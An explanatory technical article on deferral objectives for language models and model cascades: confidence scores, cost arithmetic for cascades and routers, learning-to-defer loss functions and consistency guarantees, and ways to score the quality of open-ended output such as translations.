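# Deferral objectives for language models and model cascades

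## What does it mean for a language model to defer?

Deferral means passing a query, or part of an answer, to another model or to a person instead of relying on the first model's output. The recipient is called the expert, whether it is a larger model or a human specialist, though it can still be wrong. Operators of language models defer mainly to save money and to avoid harmful mistakes. Large models tend to be more accurate but cost more to run, so sending them questions that a small model can handle wastes money. In settings such as customer support or healthcare, a wrong answer may do enough damage that a person should review the doubtful cases.

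The idea is older than language models. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, trace it to 2001, when Viola and Jones used a series of models to speed up object detection in images. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of selective computation from 2017 onwards, 672 of which deal with choosing a model for each query.

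### From token probabilities to a confidence score

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a query and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the query asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give 0.72 to "Canberra", 0.20 to "Sydney" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

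Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, write this for a query x and an answer y of N tokens as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the i-th.

As a confidence score this product has an obvious defect: it shrinks with every extra token. Twenty tokens at probability 0.9 each multiply to about 0.12, while a two-token answer at 0.6 each comes to 0.36, so the shakier answer looks better. Wang and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the answer:

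$$r(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The minus sign turns the average into a measure of doubt. It is 0.11 for the long answer and 0.51 for the short one, which puts them back in the sensible order, with the long answer less doubtful. For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a common confidence score is the probability of the top label.

These scores measure how strongly the model favours a particular string of words, not how likely the content is to be true. A model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each gets a low score even though the two agree. Sampling several answers avoids this problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which groups equivalent answers, returns one from the largest group, and uses the size of that group as the confidence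 level. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. A system can rank queries from doubtful to safe without calibrated scores, but it needs something close to real probabilities to weigh the risk of a mistake against the resources that help would use.

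A deferral rule is a function that determines, for each query or token, whether to keep the model's output or defer to an expert. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which defers whenever the confidence score falls below a fixed number. Raising that number sends more queries to the expert.

### Four alternatives to answering

When confidence is low, the system can still return the answer and hope. Otherwise it has four options.

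Calling a larger model takes money and time, and the operator can usually estimate both in advance. It is harder to estimate what calling a person will take. Saketos and colleagues stress that a reviewer's time is limited and that each deferred query may join a queue and delay later ones. Whether a query deserves a person's attention can therefore depend on how many others are already waiting.

The system can also abstain, which means declining to answer without passing the query to another model or a person. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes abstaining as refusing to answer when uncertain, though its framework also covers unanswerable questions and requests that conflict with human values. Abstention is mathematically close to deferral. The thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats it as the special case of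 deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. For the user, the two are very different, because abstention leaves the question unanswered.

The remaining option is to ask the user a clarifying question, which helps only when the doubt comes from the query. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" On the recorded version it is Merry Clayton, and on tour it was Lisa Fischer. A larger model may know both names, but it still can't tell which performance the user means. The paper separates this uncertainty about the input from uncertainty about facts, where it is better to abstain or find someone who knows.

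*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a working rule for when a model should ask, abstain or answer. The model should ask for clarification if at least two plausible readings of the question lead to different answers that it can reliably give. It should abstain if it can't answer reliably under any reading, and it should answer an ambiguous question directly if it has only one reliable answer. The last part is debatable, because a user who asked about a singer and meant the one on tour would get the studio singer's name, with no hint that the question had another reading.

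### Deciding before or after the first answer

Systems that choose between models differ in when they make the choice. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system then decides whether to call a more expensive one. A router picks a model based on the query alone, before any model has answered. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) call the cascade's decision post-generation and the router's pre-generation.

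The timing determines what evidence is available. A router can use the query's wording and topic, and facts about the candidate models such as price, speed or speciality. A cascade can also use the small model's answer, its token probabilities, and the result of a separate checking program if there is one. However, a cascade always has to run the small model, and the user waits for two models in turn whenever the system defers. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes another difference. A one-shot router can choose any model from a large pool but cannot switch after the model has answered, while a conventional cascade can switch, but only to the next model in line.

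Both designs have been used in products. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released a router in public beta in October 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and the router uses the scores to choose a model. OpenAI introduced a better-known router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes, the router chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model using signals such as the type of conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests like "think hard about this". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan and gave them the fastest and cheapest model by default.

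The distinction is less clear in practice. Moslem and Kelleher note that many systems combine the two, for instance by using a classifier to make the first assignment and a threshold to trigger escalation afterwards. Other arrangements are looser, such as Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, which lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one during a task.

### What a cascade costs

Every query in a cascade goes through the small model, and some go through the large one as well. If the small model costs $C_S$ per query, the large one costs $C_L$, and the system defers a share d of the queries, the average cost is

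$$C_S + d \cdot C_L.$$

If a small model costs 1 unit per query and a large one costs 10, deferring 30% of queries costs an average of 1 + 3 = 4 units per query, against 10 for sending everything to the large model. At 90% deferral the cascade costs 1 + 9 = 10 units and saves nothing. Above 90% it costs more than always using the large model, because the operator pays to run the small model on every query and discards nearly all of its answers. The break-even deferral rate is $1 - C_S/C_L$, where $C_S$ and $C_L$ are the small and large models' costs per query. Rabanser and colleagues use a small model at 20% of the large one's cost, so their cascade breaks even at 80% deferral. Its cost ranges from 0.2 times the large model's with no deferral to 1.2 times with full deferral.

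A ratio of ten is realistic. The AI developer Anthropic lists its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and its much stronger model Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 and $50. Newer versions of both exist. Price per token is only a rough guide to price per query, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same question.

A router that sent the same 30% of queries straight to the large model would use 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 units per query, plus whatever the router itself uses. Not counting the router, the cascade in this example uses 0.3 units more per query so that it can inspect an answer before deciding whether to defer.

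The cost depends only on how many queries the system defers. The accuracy depends on which ones. Suppose that out of 100 queries the small model gets 70 right, and the large model gets those 70 right plus another 20. (Rabanser and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption, that the small model also fails wherever the large one does.) The possible outcomes then range widely:

| What the cascade defers | Average cost per query | Correct answers out of 100 |
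|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 70 |
| Everything | 11 | 90 |
| 30 queries at random | 4 | 76 on average |
| 30 queries that the small model has right | 4 | 70 |
| The 30 queries that the small model has wrong | 4 | 90 |
| The 20 queries that only the large model gets right | 3 | 90 |

Only an oracle, an idealised rule with advance knowledge of which outputs will be right, could achieve the bottom row. It beats the row above because the large model also fails on ten of the 30 queries that the small model gets wrong, and deferring those ten costs money without correcting any errors. The deferral rule in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore estimates the probability that the small model is wrong and the large model is right, whereas a plain threshold uses only the small model's uncertainty.

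### The best model alone and the best model for the pair

The table takes both models as given, but a developer who can train them must choose what to train them for. Developers usually make each model as accurate as possible on its own and connect them afterwards. Wang and colleagues call such models "cascade-oblivious". The alternative is to train for team utility, which is the value of the whole system's output minus what it takes to produce, such as money, time and human effort. In practice, researchers often minimise a deferral loss, which penalises the model's error when it answers and the use of the expert when it defers.

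Which small model is better can depend on which of these targets is used. As before, the large model gets 90 of 100 queries right and the deferral rate is 30%. Small model A gets 75 right, but its confidence scores carry no information, so the cascade in effect defers at random and gets about 80 right. Small model B gets only 70 right, but its 30 least confident answers are exactly its 30 errors, and the cascade gets 90 right. The cascade therefore gets about ten more queries right with model B, even though model A is more accurate alone.

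One source of the disagreement is confidence. The small model's scores determine which model answers, so training that changes only the scores can change the pair's result. Another source is the small model's limited capacity. Wang and colleagues argue that the small model should preferably not use that capacity on hard queries that will go to the large model anyway. Improving on those queries does not improve the pair's result, while the same effort might have fixed an error on a query that the small model keeps.

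Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument about people who work with a classifier in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They argue that the most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best one to work with, just as the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. A person accepts the classifier's recommendation when its confidence is high and otherwise solves the task unaided, which takes more effort. The classifier's accuracy therefore matters only when the person accepts. In their example, two classifiers each separate points on a plane with a straight line, and the team does better with the second classifier even though it is less accurate. The second line misclassifies a cluster that the first gets right, but it moves another cluster out of the low-confidence region, so the person no longer has to classify those points unaided.

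The argument depends on the model being limited in some way, as the line in that illustration is limited because it cannot bend. Bansal and colleagues tie the argument to models with a fixed inductive bias, meaning roughly a restricted family of patterns that the model can represent. A model with enough capacity to be confidently right on every query would satisfy both targets at once. The size of the conflict is therefore an empirical question, and it is probably larger for very small models. Team training also has a practical drawback. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that cascades are attractive partly because operators can use existing models and adjust only how often to call the large one. A small model tuned to one large model may lose some of its advantage when the large model changes.

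For multiple-choice questions, it is fairly clear that a deferring system should optimise accuracy minus costs. For an essay, a summary or a long conversation, no single output is correct, so someone has to define a good team result before a system can be trained for it. Another question is whether optimising the team result works better than simply deferring when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that such a threshold takes no account of the second model's errors, but that it often works remarkably well. It also requires no retraining of either model, so any method that trains for the team result has to improve on it by enough to justify the extra training.

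## What loss should a deferring system minimise?

The oldest answer comes from pattern recognition and involves no expert. A classifier either predicts a label or refuses, and each refusal incurs a fixed loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for refusing and related the error rate to the refusal rate. In Chow's model, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes it, the classifier should refuse whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its top label has a probability of at least 0.8.

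Chow's rule, a confidence threshold, is optimal if the probabilities are true, but real classifiers only estimate them. The thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* describes two responses. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) proposed using several thresholds instead of one when the estimates contain errors. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) argued that thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one, and that developers should train a separate function to decide when to refuse.

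### Letting the price depend on the expert

A fixed penalty for refusing makes sense if nobody answers after a refusal, or if whoever answers is equally reliable on every query. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where neither condition holds. A model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper therefore replaces the fixed penalty with the expert's loss on each case. It calls the resulting problem learning to defer, which includes abstention as a special case.

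Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the objective for any number of labels. Let h(x) be the model's label for query x, m the expert's label and y the correct one. The deferral rule r(x) is 0 to keep the model's answer and 1 to defer. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every call to the expert adds a fee c, the deferral loss on one query is

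$$L = \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \big(\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + c\big)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only one half of the sum applies to each query. If the system keeps the answer, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If it defers, the model's own error doesn't count, and the loss is the fee, plus 1 if the expert is wrong.

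The fee c is the cost of one call as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer, so if c = 0.1 and a wrong answer does $5 of damage, a call costs 50 cents. In a cascade, the fee is the large model's full price. For a router, it is the difference between the two models' prices. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) also allows a weight on the expert's errors, for operators who consider them more or less serious than the model's.

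The best rule follows from comparing expected losses. Let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the model is right on query x, and $p_E(x)$ the probability that the expert is. Keeping the answer costs $1 - p_M(x)$ on average, and deferring costs $1 - p_E(x) + c$. Deferring is cheaper when

$$p_E(x) - p_M(x) > c.$$

Three queries with c = 0.1 show how this differs from a threshold on the model's confidence:

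| Query | P(model right) | P(expert right) | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if deferred | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Keep |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Defer |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Keep |

The model is least confident about C, but the expert is only 0.05 better there, which is less than the fee of 0.1. Only B is worth deferring, but no threshold on the model's confidence defers B alone, because any threshold high enough to defer B at 0.60 also defers C at 0.30.

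The mistake adds little loss in this example. The best decisions give a total expected loss of 1.20 over the three queries, and a threshold of 0.65 gives 1.25, which still beats always deferring (1.30) and never deferring (1.40). The mistake adds more loss when the expert is especially bad where the model is unsure, as with the doctor and the unpigmented melanomas. If the expert were right on C only 10% of the time, the same threshold would give a total of 1.50, which is worse than never deferring. How often real pairs of models behave like this has to be measured.

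The loss also counts all errors alike, regardless of whom they affect. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets to be labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured the gap between how often systems wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English and in other English. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups, and 0.449 when the more confident of the two labelled each tweet. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for such gaps to the loss.

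### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Nobody knows $p_M$ and $p_E$ in advance, so the system has to learn the rule from examples. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which measures how a tiny change in each parameter affects the loss and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change usually leaves the deferral loss the same. Suppose a network gives deferral a score of 1.0 and its best label a score of 2.0, and the system picks the option with the higher score. Raising the deferral score to 1.1 changes neither the decision nor the loss, so the gradient is zero. When the deferral score passes 2.0, the decision changes and the loss jumps. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) calls direct minimisation of the deferral loss computationally intractable for most families of models.

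Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more label. A network for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, which a softmax function converts into positive numbers q that add up to 1. The surrogate loss on one training example is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

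The left term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which pushes up the output for the correct label. The right term pushes up the deferral output, but only on examples where the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag show that when the loss is minimised, the output for each label i is $P(y=i \mid x)/(1+p_E)$ and the deferral output is $p_E/(1+p_E)$. These share a denominator, so the deferral output is the largest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label. On query B, the best label gets 0.60/1.90 = 0.32 and deferral gets 0.90/1.90 = 0.47, so the system defers.

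This version has one expert and no fee. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives a family of surrogate losses with an extra output and a separate cost for each expert. The best rule is then to let the model or expert with the lowest expected cost answer.

### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it leads to good deferral decisions. The weakest guarantee is Bayes consistency, which means that if training could choose among all possible functions, minimising the expected surrogate loss would also minimise the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for deferral. However, a real network is limited to a restricted family of functions, which the literature calls H, and the best function overall may lie outside it.

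An H-consistency bound deals with the restricted family. Write $R_{\text{def}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{sur}}(h)$ for the expected deferral and surrogate losses of a model h, with a star for the lowest value that any member of H achieves. The bound has the form

$$R_{\text{def}}(h) - R^*_{\text{def}} + G_{\text{def}} \le \Gamma\big(R_{\text{sur}}(h) - R^*_{\text{sur}} + G_{\text{sur}}\big),$$

where Γ is a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. Each G measures how much better the family could do if it were free to pick a different member for every query, and it disappears when H contains all functions. The bound holds for every model in H, so it applies to a half-trained model as well as to the ideal one.

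The usefulness of such a bound depends on Γ. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for unrestricted functions with $\Gamma(u) = 2\sqrt{Cu}$, where C is an upper limit on the costs. With C = 1, a surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees a deferral loss within 0.2 of its minimum. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.02, the surrogate loss must be within 0.0001. In the three-query example, the threshold of 0.65 was only about 0.017 per query worse than the best rule, so this bound could guarantee that a network beats the threshold only if training brought the surrogate loss extremely close to its minimum.

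A separate property, realizable H-consistency, requires that if some member of H has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate over H finds a member with zero deferral loss. Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. An H-consistency bound implies realizable H-consistency in ordinary classification, but not in deferral. Mao and colleagues found losses for a single expert that have all three properties, and in 2025 they extended the result to several experts.

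None of these properties guarantees a good system. If H contains only poor models, the best of them is still poor. Training can fail to reach the minimum of the loss, or the network can overfit a small training set. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* also cites recent work in which models trained with consistent deferral losses fit the training data badly.

### Training the model and the rule together or in turn

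One-stage training adjusts the model and the deferral rule together. Two-stage training first trains the model as usual, then freezes it and trains the rule.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate what the second approach can lose. Their data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model is linear. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates the labels in neither. Joint training can give the larger group to the expert and fit the model to the smaller one. In 200 randomly generated problems of this kind, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.39 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. The gain appeared only when the loss was tuned so that the model's label term ignored every example the expert had right. With the standard surrogate loss, joint training only matched separate training.

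On real data the gains were smaller and depended on the amount of data. Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with a baseline that trained one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then gave the query to whichever was more confident. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert that was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training gained 1.01 points on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert that knew five classes, it reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for the baseline. On the tweets, with an expert less accurate on African-American English, the two methods were almost level, at 92.91% and 92.42%. Because the baseline also models the expert, which makes it stronger than a plain threshold, the experiments measure the benefit of joint training but not how much a system gains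 from modelling the expert at all.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect small gains from joint training for large models. It bounds the worst-case advantage of joint training by the complexity of the deferral rule divided by that of the classifier, so joint training can add little when the classifier is very flexible and the deferral rule is simple. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that individual and team accuracy conflict because of a model's limits.

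For language models, two-stage training lets the operator use existing models as they are, including those available only through a paid interface. Replacing an expert means retraining only a small router. The loss is also simpler. If $c_j$ is the penalty for giving the query to option j, with the original model as one of the options, the loss is $c_j$ for whichever option the rule picks. The rule chooses among a handful of models, however many answers each of them could give. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) applies this approach to predicting continuous quantities, where there is no finite list of labels.

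### A test on extractive question answering

*Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024; published at the AISTATS conference in 2026) applies two-stage deferral to language models. In extractive question answering, the system gets a question and a passage and must return the stretch of the passage that answers the question. An answer consists of a start position and an end position, so there are finitely many possible answers and each position is either right or wrong.

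A small device has room for one general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-1B, and can call two remote models that do only this task, ALBERT-Base and the larger ALBERT-XXL. A deferral network of 4.39 million parameters reads the question and passage and scores each of the three models twice, once for the answer's start position and once for its end. The system adds the two scores and sends the query to the model with the highest total. In training, the surrogate loss weights each model by the sum of the other models' costs on that example, so it favours a model most strongly when the others are wrong or have high fees. The fee for ALBERT-XXL was about 1.4 times that for ALBERT-Base, although ALBERT-XXL needs 28 times the computation.

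Montreuil and colleagues tested on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. These scores show the percentage of each model's answers that exactly match the reference, without deferral. Computation is in billions of operations for a 384-token input. The ensemble combines the votes of several models.

| Model | Computation | SQuADv1 | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 374 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
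| ALBERT-Base | 33 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 86.6 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 928 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,680 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 48.5 |
| Ensemble | 1,334 | 84.6 | 81.1 | 88.8 |

At every fee Montreuil and colleagues tried, the trained rule had a much lower deferral loss than random allocation. As the fees rose, the rule sent fewer queries to ALBERT-XXL and more to ALBERT-Base, and the number of exact matches fell gradually. They also report at least four times the efficiency of running Llama-3-8B on the device.

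So the rule responds to costs as the theory requires, but the study is weak evidence that it beats something simpler. ALBERT-Base outscores Llama-3.2-1B by 34 to 45 points with less than a tenth of the computation, so sending every question to ALBERT-Base would be hard to beat. Another experiment compared the method with three existing routers on SQuADv1, using ALBERT-Base as the model and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee, all four scored 84.2%, the same as ALBERT-Base without deferral, while always calling ALBERT-XXL would have given 89.4%. With a fee of 0.25, the new method achieved 12.16 exact-match points per unit of cost, against about 3.4 for the others, but a system can raise that ratio by rarely calling the expert. The study has no comparison with a confidence threshold.

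### Where the theory stops fitting free text

The one-stage losses need a separate output for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, so no network can have one output for each. Applying the loss to one token at a time shortens the list to 50,000, but the tokens depend on one another. Montreuil and colleagues assume that even an answer's start and end positions are independent given the question and passage. Two-stage training avoids the long list of answers, though it still needs a cost for each model's output.

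That cost is hard to define when answers aren't simply right or wrong. One of the study's example question-answering prompts asks where the Eiffel Tower is and gives the answer "Paris, France". A model that returned "Paris" would score zero under exact matching. F1, a common alternative, gives partial credit for overlapping words. On SQuADv1, ALBERT-XXL leads Llama-3-8B by 21.6 points under exact matching but by only 14.7 under F1. If the operator charged a fee worth 18 points for using ALBERT-XXL, always calling it instead of Llama-3-8B would be worthwhile under exact matching but not under F1. The mathematics can handle graded scores, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves its bound for any bounded loss. But someone has to choose the score and decide how many points a call is worth, which is much harder for an essay than counting errors.

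The standard losses also require the expert's output on every training query. If the expert is a large model, this means paying to run it on the whole training set, and if it is a person, the cost may be prohibitive. Mozannar and Sontag tested a workaround on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human annotator. They trained a network to predict the annotator's errors from 5,000 labelled images, then used its predictions for 50,000 more images that the annotator had not labelled. The resulting system reached 96.29% accuracy and deferred 48% of the images, while separately trained confidence scores reached 95.09% and deferred 21%. Neither system was charged for calls to the annotator. If an error counts as 1, a fee above about 0.04 per call would have cancelled the gain.

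Filling in missing outcomes also adds noise. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* analyses training data in which the developer has paid to observe the outcomes of only some options on each query. Giving the observed outcomes extra weight keeps the cost estimates right on average. But if the developer observes one of K options at random, the part of the variance that comes from the option's own errors grows K-fold. Free-text answers make the data even more expensive, because a language model can give a different answer each time it runs, and someone has to grade every answer before it can be used for training.

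## What counts as a good team result when the output is open-ended text?

Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism, has few expert translators, and they don't all translate alike. Metzger (2026) points out in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* that a plain modern translation and a literal scholarly one can both be defensible while sharing few words. A fluent translation can also reverse who did what to whom. Exact matching against one reference would reject most of the good translations, and marking each translation only as right or wrong would treat a clumsy phrase the same as a reversed meaning.

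Two accurate summaries can keep different facts, and the better one depends on what the reader needs. It may take months to find out whether advice was good.

The deferral loss itself needs only a small change. Give each output a quality score Q between 0 and 1, and let the shortfall 1 − Q replace the error. If $Q_M$ and $Q_E$ are the quality of the model's and the expert's outputs and c is the fee, the best rule is now to defer when

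$$E[Q_E - Q_M \mid x] > c,$$

that is, when the expected improvement on query x exceeds the fee. If Q can only be 0 or 1, this is the earlier rule for right and wrong answers. The hard part is choosing Q.

### Candidate measures of quality

**Reference metrics** compare an output with a reference written by a person. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and divides by the reference's length. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, penalizes differences in wording less. Developers can score both models' outputs on the training queries and use the scores directly in the loss as $Q_M$ and $Q_E$.

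These metrics are easy to run and give repeatable results, but their scores depend heavily on the reference. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese sentence with the reference translation "I can say whatever I want." A small model's "I like to say whatever I want to say" scored 93.52 out of 100, and a larger model's "I like to speak my mind" scored 57.19. Luo and colleagues consider the larger model's translation a real change of meaning, but 36 points is a heavy penalty for a phrase that many readers would accept. Live queries have no reference, so the metric can help train a deferral rule but can't be used to decide whether to defer a live query.

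**Learned quality estimators** predict human ratings from the source and the output alone, so they can supply Q in training and serve as the deferral rule afterwards. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) found that COMETKiwi, a widely used estimator for translation, fails to detect faults that matter to clients of commercial translation services. It gave the same score to a French sentence with and without the special space that belongs before an exclamation mark. It also gave 84.20 to a German translation that filled in a blank the source had left open, and 78.89 to the correct version.

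Estimators may also be less reliable for better translators. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, used about 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia, each with nine machine translations into French and a final version that human editors produced from them. DeepSeek-R1's translations were closest to the final versions by both TER and COMET, but COMETKiwi ranked that model only fifth on average. COMETKiwi's rank correlation with reference-based COMET was 0.53 for one of the weakest systems and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. If an estimator underrates the larger model, a system trained on its scores will defer too rarely.

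**Pairwise preferences** avoid the need for an absolute score, since raters only say which of two outputs is better. A reward model turns these choices into numbers. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 to 88%. This suits deferral, which also compares two outputs for the same query, and the difference $r_E - r_M$ can stand in for $Q_E - Q_M$. But the scores have no natural unit, so someone still has to decide how large a lead justifies the fee. A slight preference that all raters share produces a large lead, even if none of them would pay for the improvement.

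Hämmerl and colleagues train an estimator on both preferences and absolute scores. They treat a human-edited translation as better than the unedited one and train the estimator to score it at least 0.02 higher. They also train it on artificial scores that measure how close the unedited text is to the edited one. They argue that an estimator needs both signals to both rank translations of the same sentence and give scores that are comparable across sentences.

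**Rubric scores** total the penalty points assigned to each fault in an output. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, describe the scheme from a 2023 machine translation competition. A major error adds 5 points, or 25 if the output isn't a translation at all. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only fluency or punctuation. These points can replace 1 − Q in the loss after rescaling. A rubric separates severe faults from trivial ones, but someone has to choose the weights. This scheme penalizes five minor errors as much as one major error, and a wrong dose in a medical leaflet as much as a wrong name. Judges also disagree. Metzger and a panel of three language models each labelled 500 Pali translations as valid, a minor error or a major error, and their labels matched on 72.4% of them.

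**Later task success** is the most direct measure, for example whether a technician could follow a translated manual or whether a customer had to write again. It enters the loss as the same right-or-wrong term as before, 0 for success and 1 for failure, and it can reveal faults that no rater noticed. However, the result arrives late and depends on much besides the text. The operator also sees it only for the output that the system delivered, not for the other model's answer. Sending some queries to each model at random would give a fair comparison on average, but some queries would go to the less suitable model.

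**Editing time** is a useful measure when a person will correct the output anyway, because the operator already pays for that time. *Time Is Effort* (2025) distinguishes editing time from technical effort, such as the number of edits or keystrokes, and from cognitive effort. Changing a single word can require a long dictionary search. Editing time also depends on the editor. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) logged professional translators as they corrected machine translations. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included factors such as the individual translator and segment, but only 41% without them.

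Editing effort can also disagree with the other measures. In Marmonier and colleagues' data, longer source sentences tended to get worse COMET scores, but length had almost no correlation with TER. A rule that defers long sentences would therefore seem well targeted if judged by COMET and nearly useless if judged by TER. Editing time belongs with the costs in the loss, and treating it as poor quality as well would count it twice. If every text is equally good after editing, the quality term is the same for all options and the system only has to minimise time and money.

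### Team utility as a weighted sum

Team utility puts quality and costs on one scale:

$$U = Q - w_m M - w_t T - w_h H.$$

M is the money spent, T is the delay, and H is human effort, such as minutes of an editor's time or the trouble a user takes to answer a clarifying question. Each weight w converts one of these into quality points. Maximising average U is the same as minimising the deferral loss when the fee includes all the extra money, delay and human effort that deferral requires.

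In this invented example, quality runs from 0 to 100, a cent is worth one point, and no person is involved. The cost of deferring includes the cost of the small model's first attempt.

| Decision | Quality | Money (cents) | Delay (seconds) | U at 0.5 points per second | U at 1.5 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the small model's translation | 78 | 0.1 | 2 | 76.9 | 74.9 |
| Defer to the large model | 86 | 1.1 | 8 | 80.9 | 72.9 |

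Deferring raises quality by 8 points and adds a monetary cost equivalent to 1 point, so it is worthwhile as long as the penalty for the six extra seconds is less than 7 points, or about 1.17 points per second. A publisher translating a catalogue overnight might set the weight on delay close to zero, while a live chat service could set it high enough to keep almost everything on the small model. The weight on human effort may also have to vary, since an editor's time is worth more when other work is waiting.

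### Fixing a budget or a quality floor instead

Few operators can say how many quality points a second is worth, but many know how much they can spend. Luo and colleagues therefore fix the share p of translations that may go to the large model and maximise average quality. Let z be 1 if the system uses the large model and 0 otherwise, and let $g = q_L - q_S$ be the large model's gain in quality over the small one. Average quality is then

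$$E[q_S] + E[z \cdot g].$$

The left term doesn't depend on the deferral rule, so the best rule ranks the queries by gain and sends the top share p to the large model.

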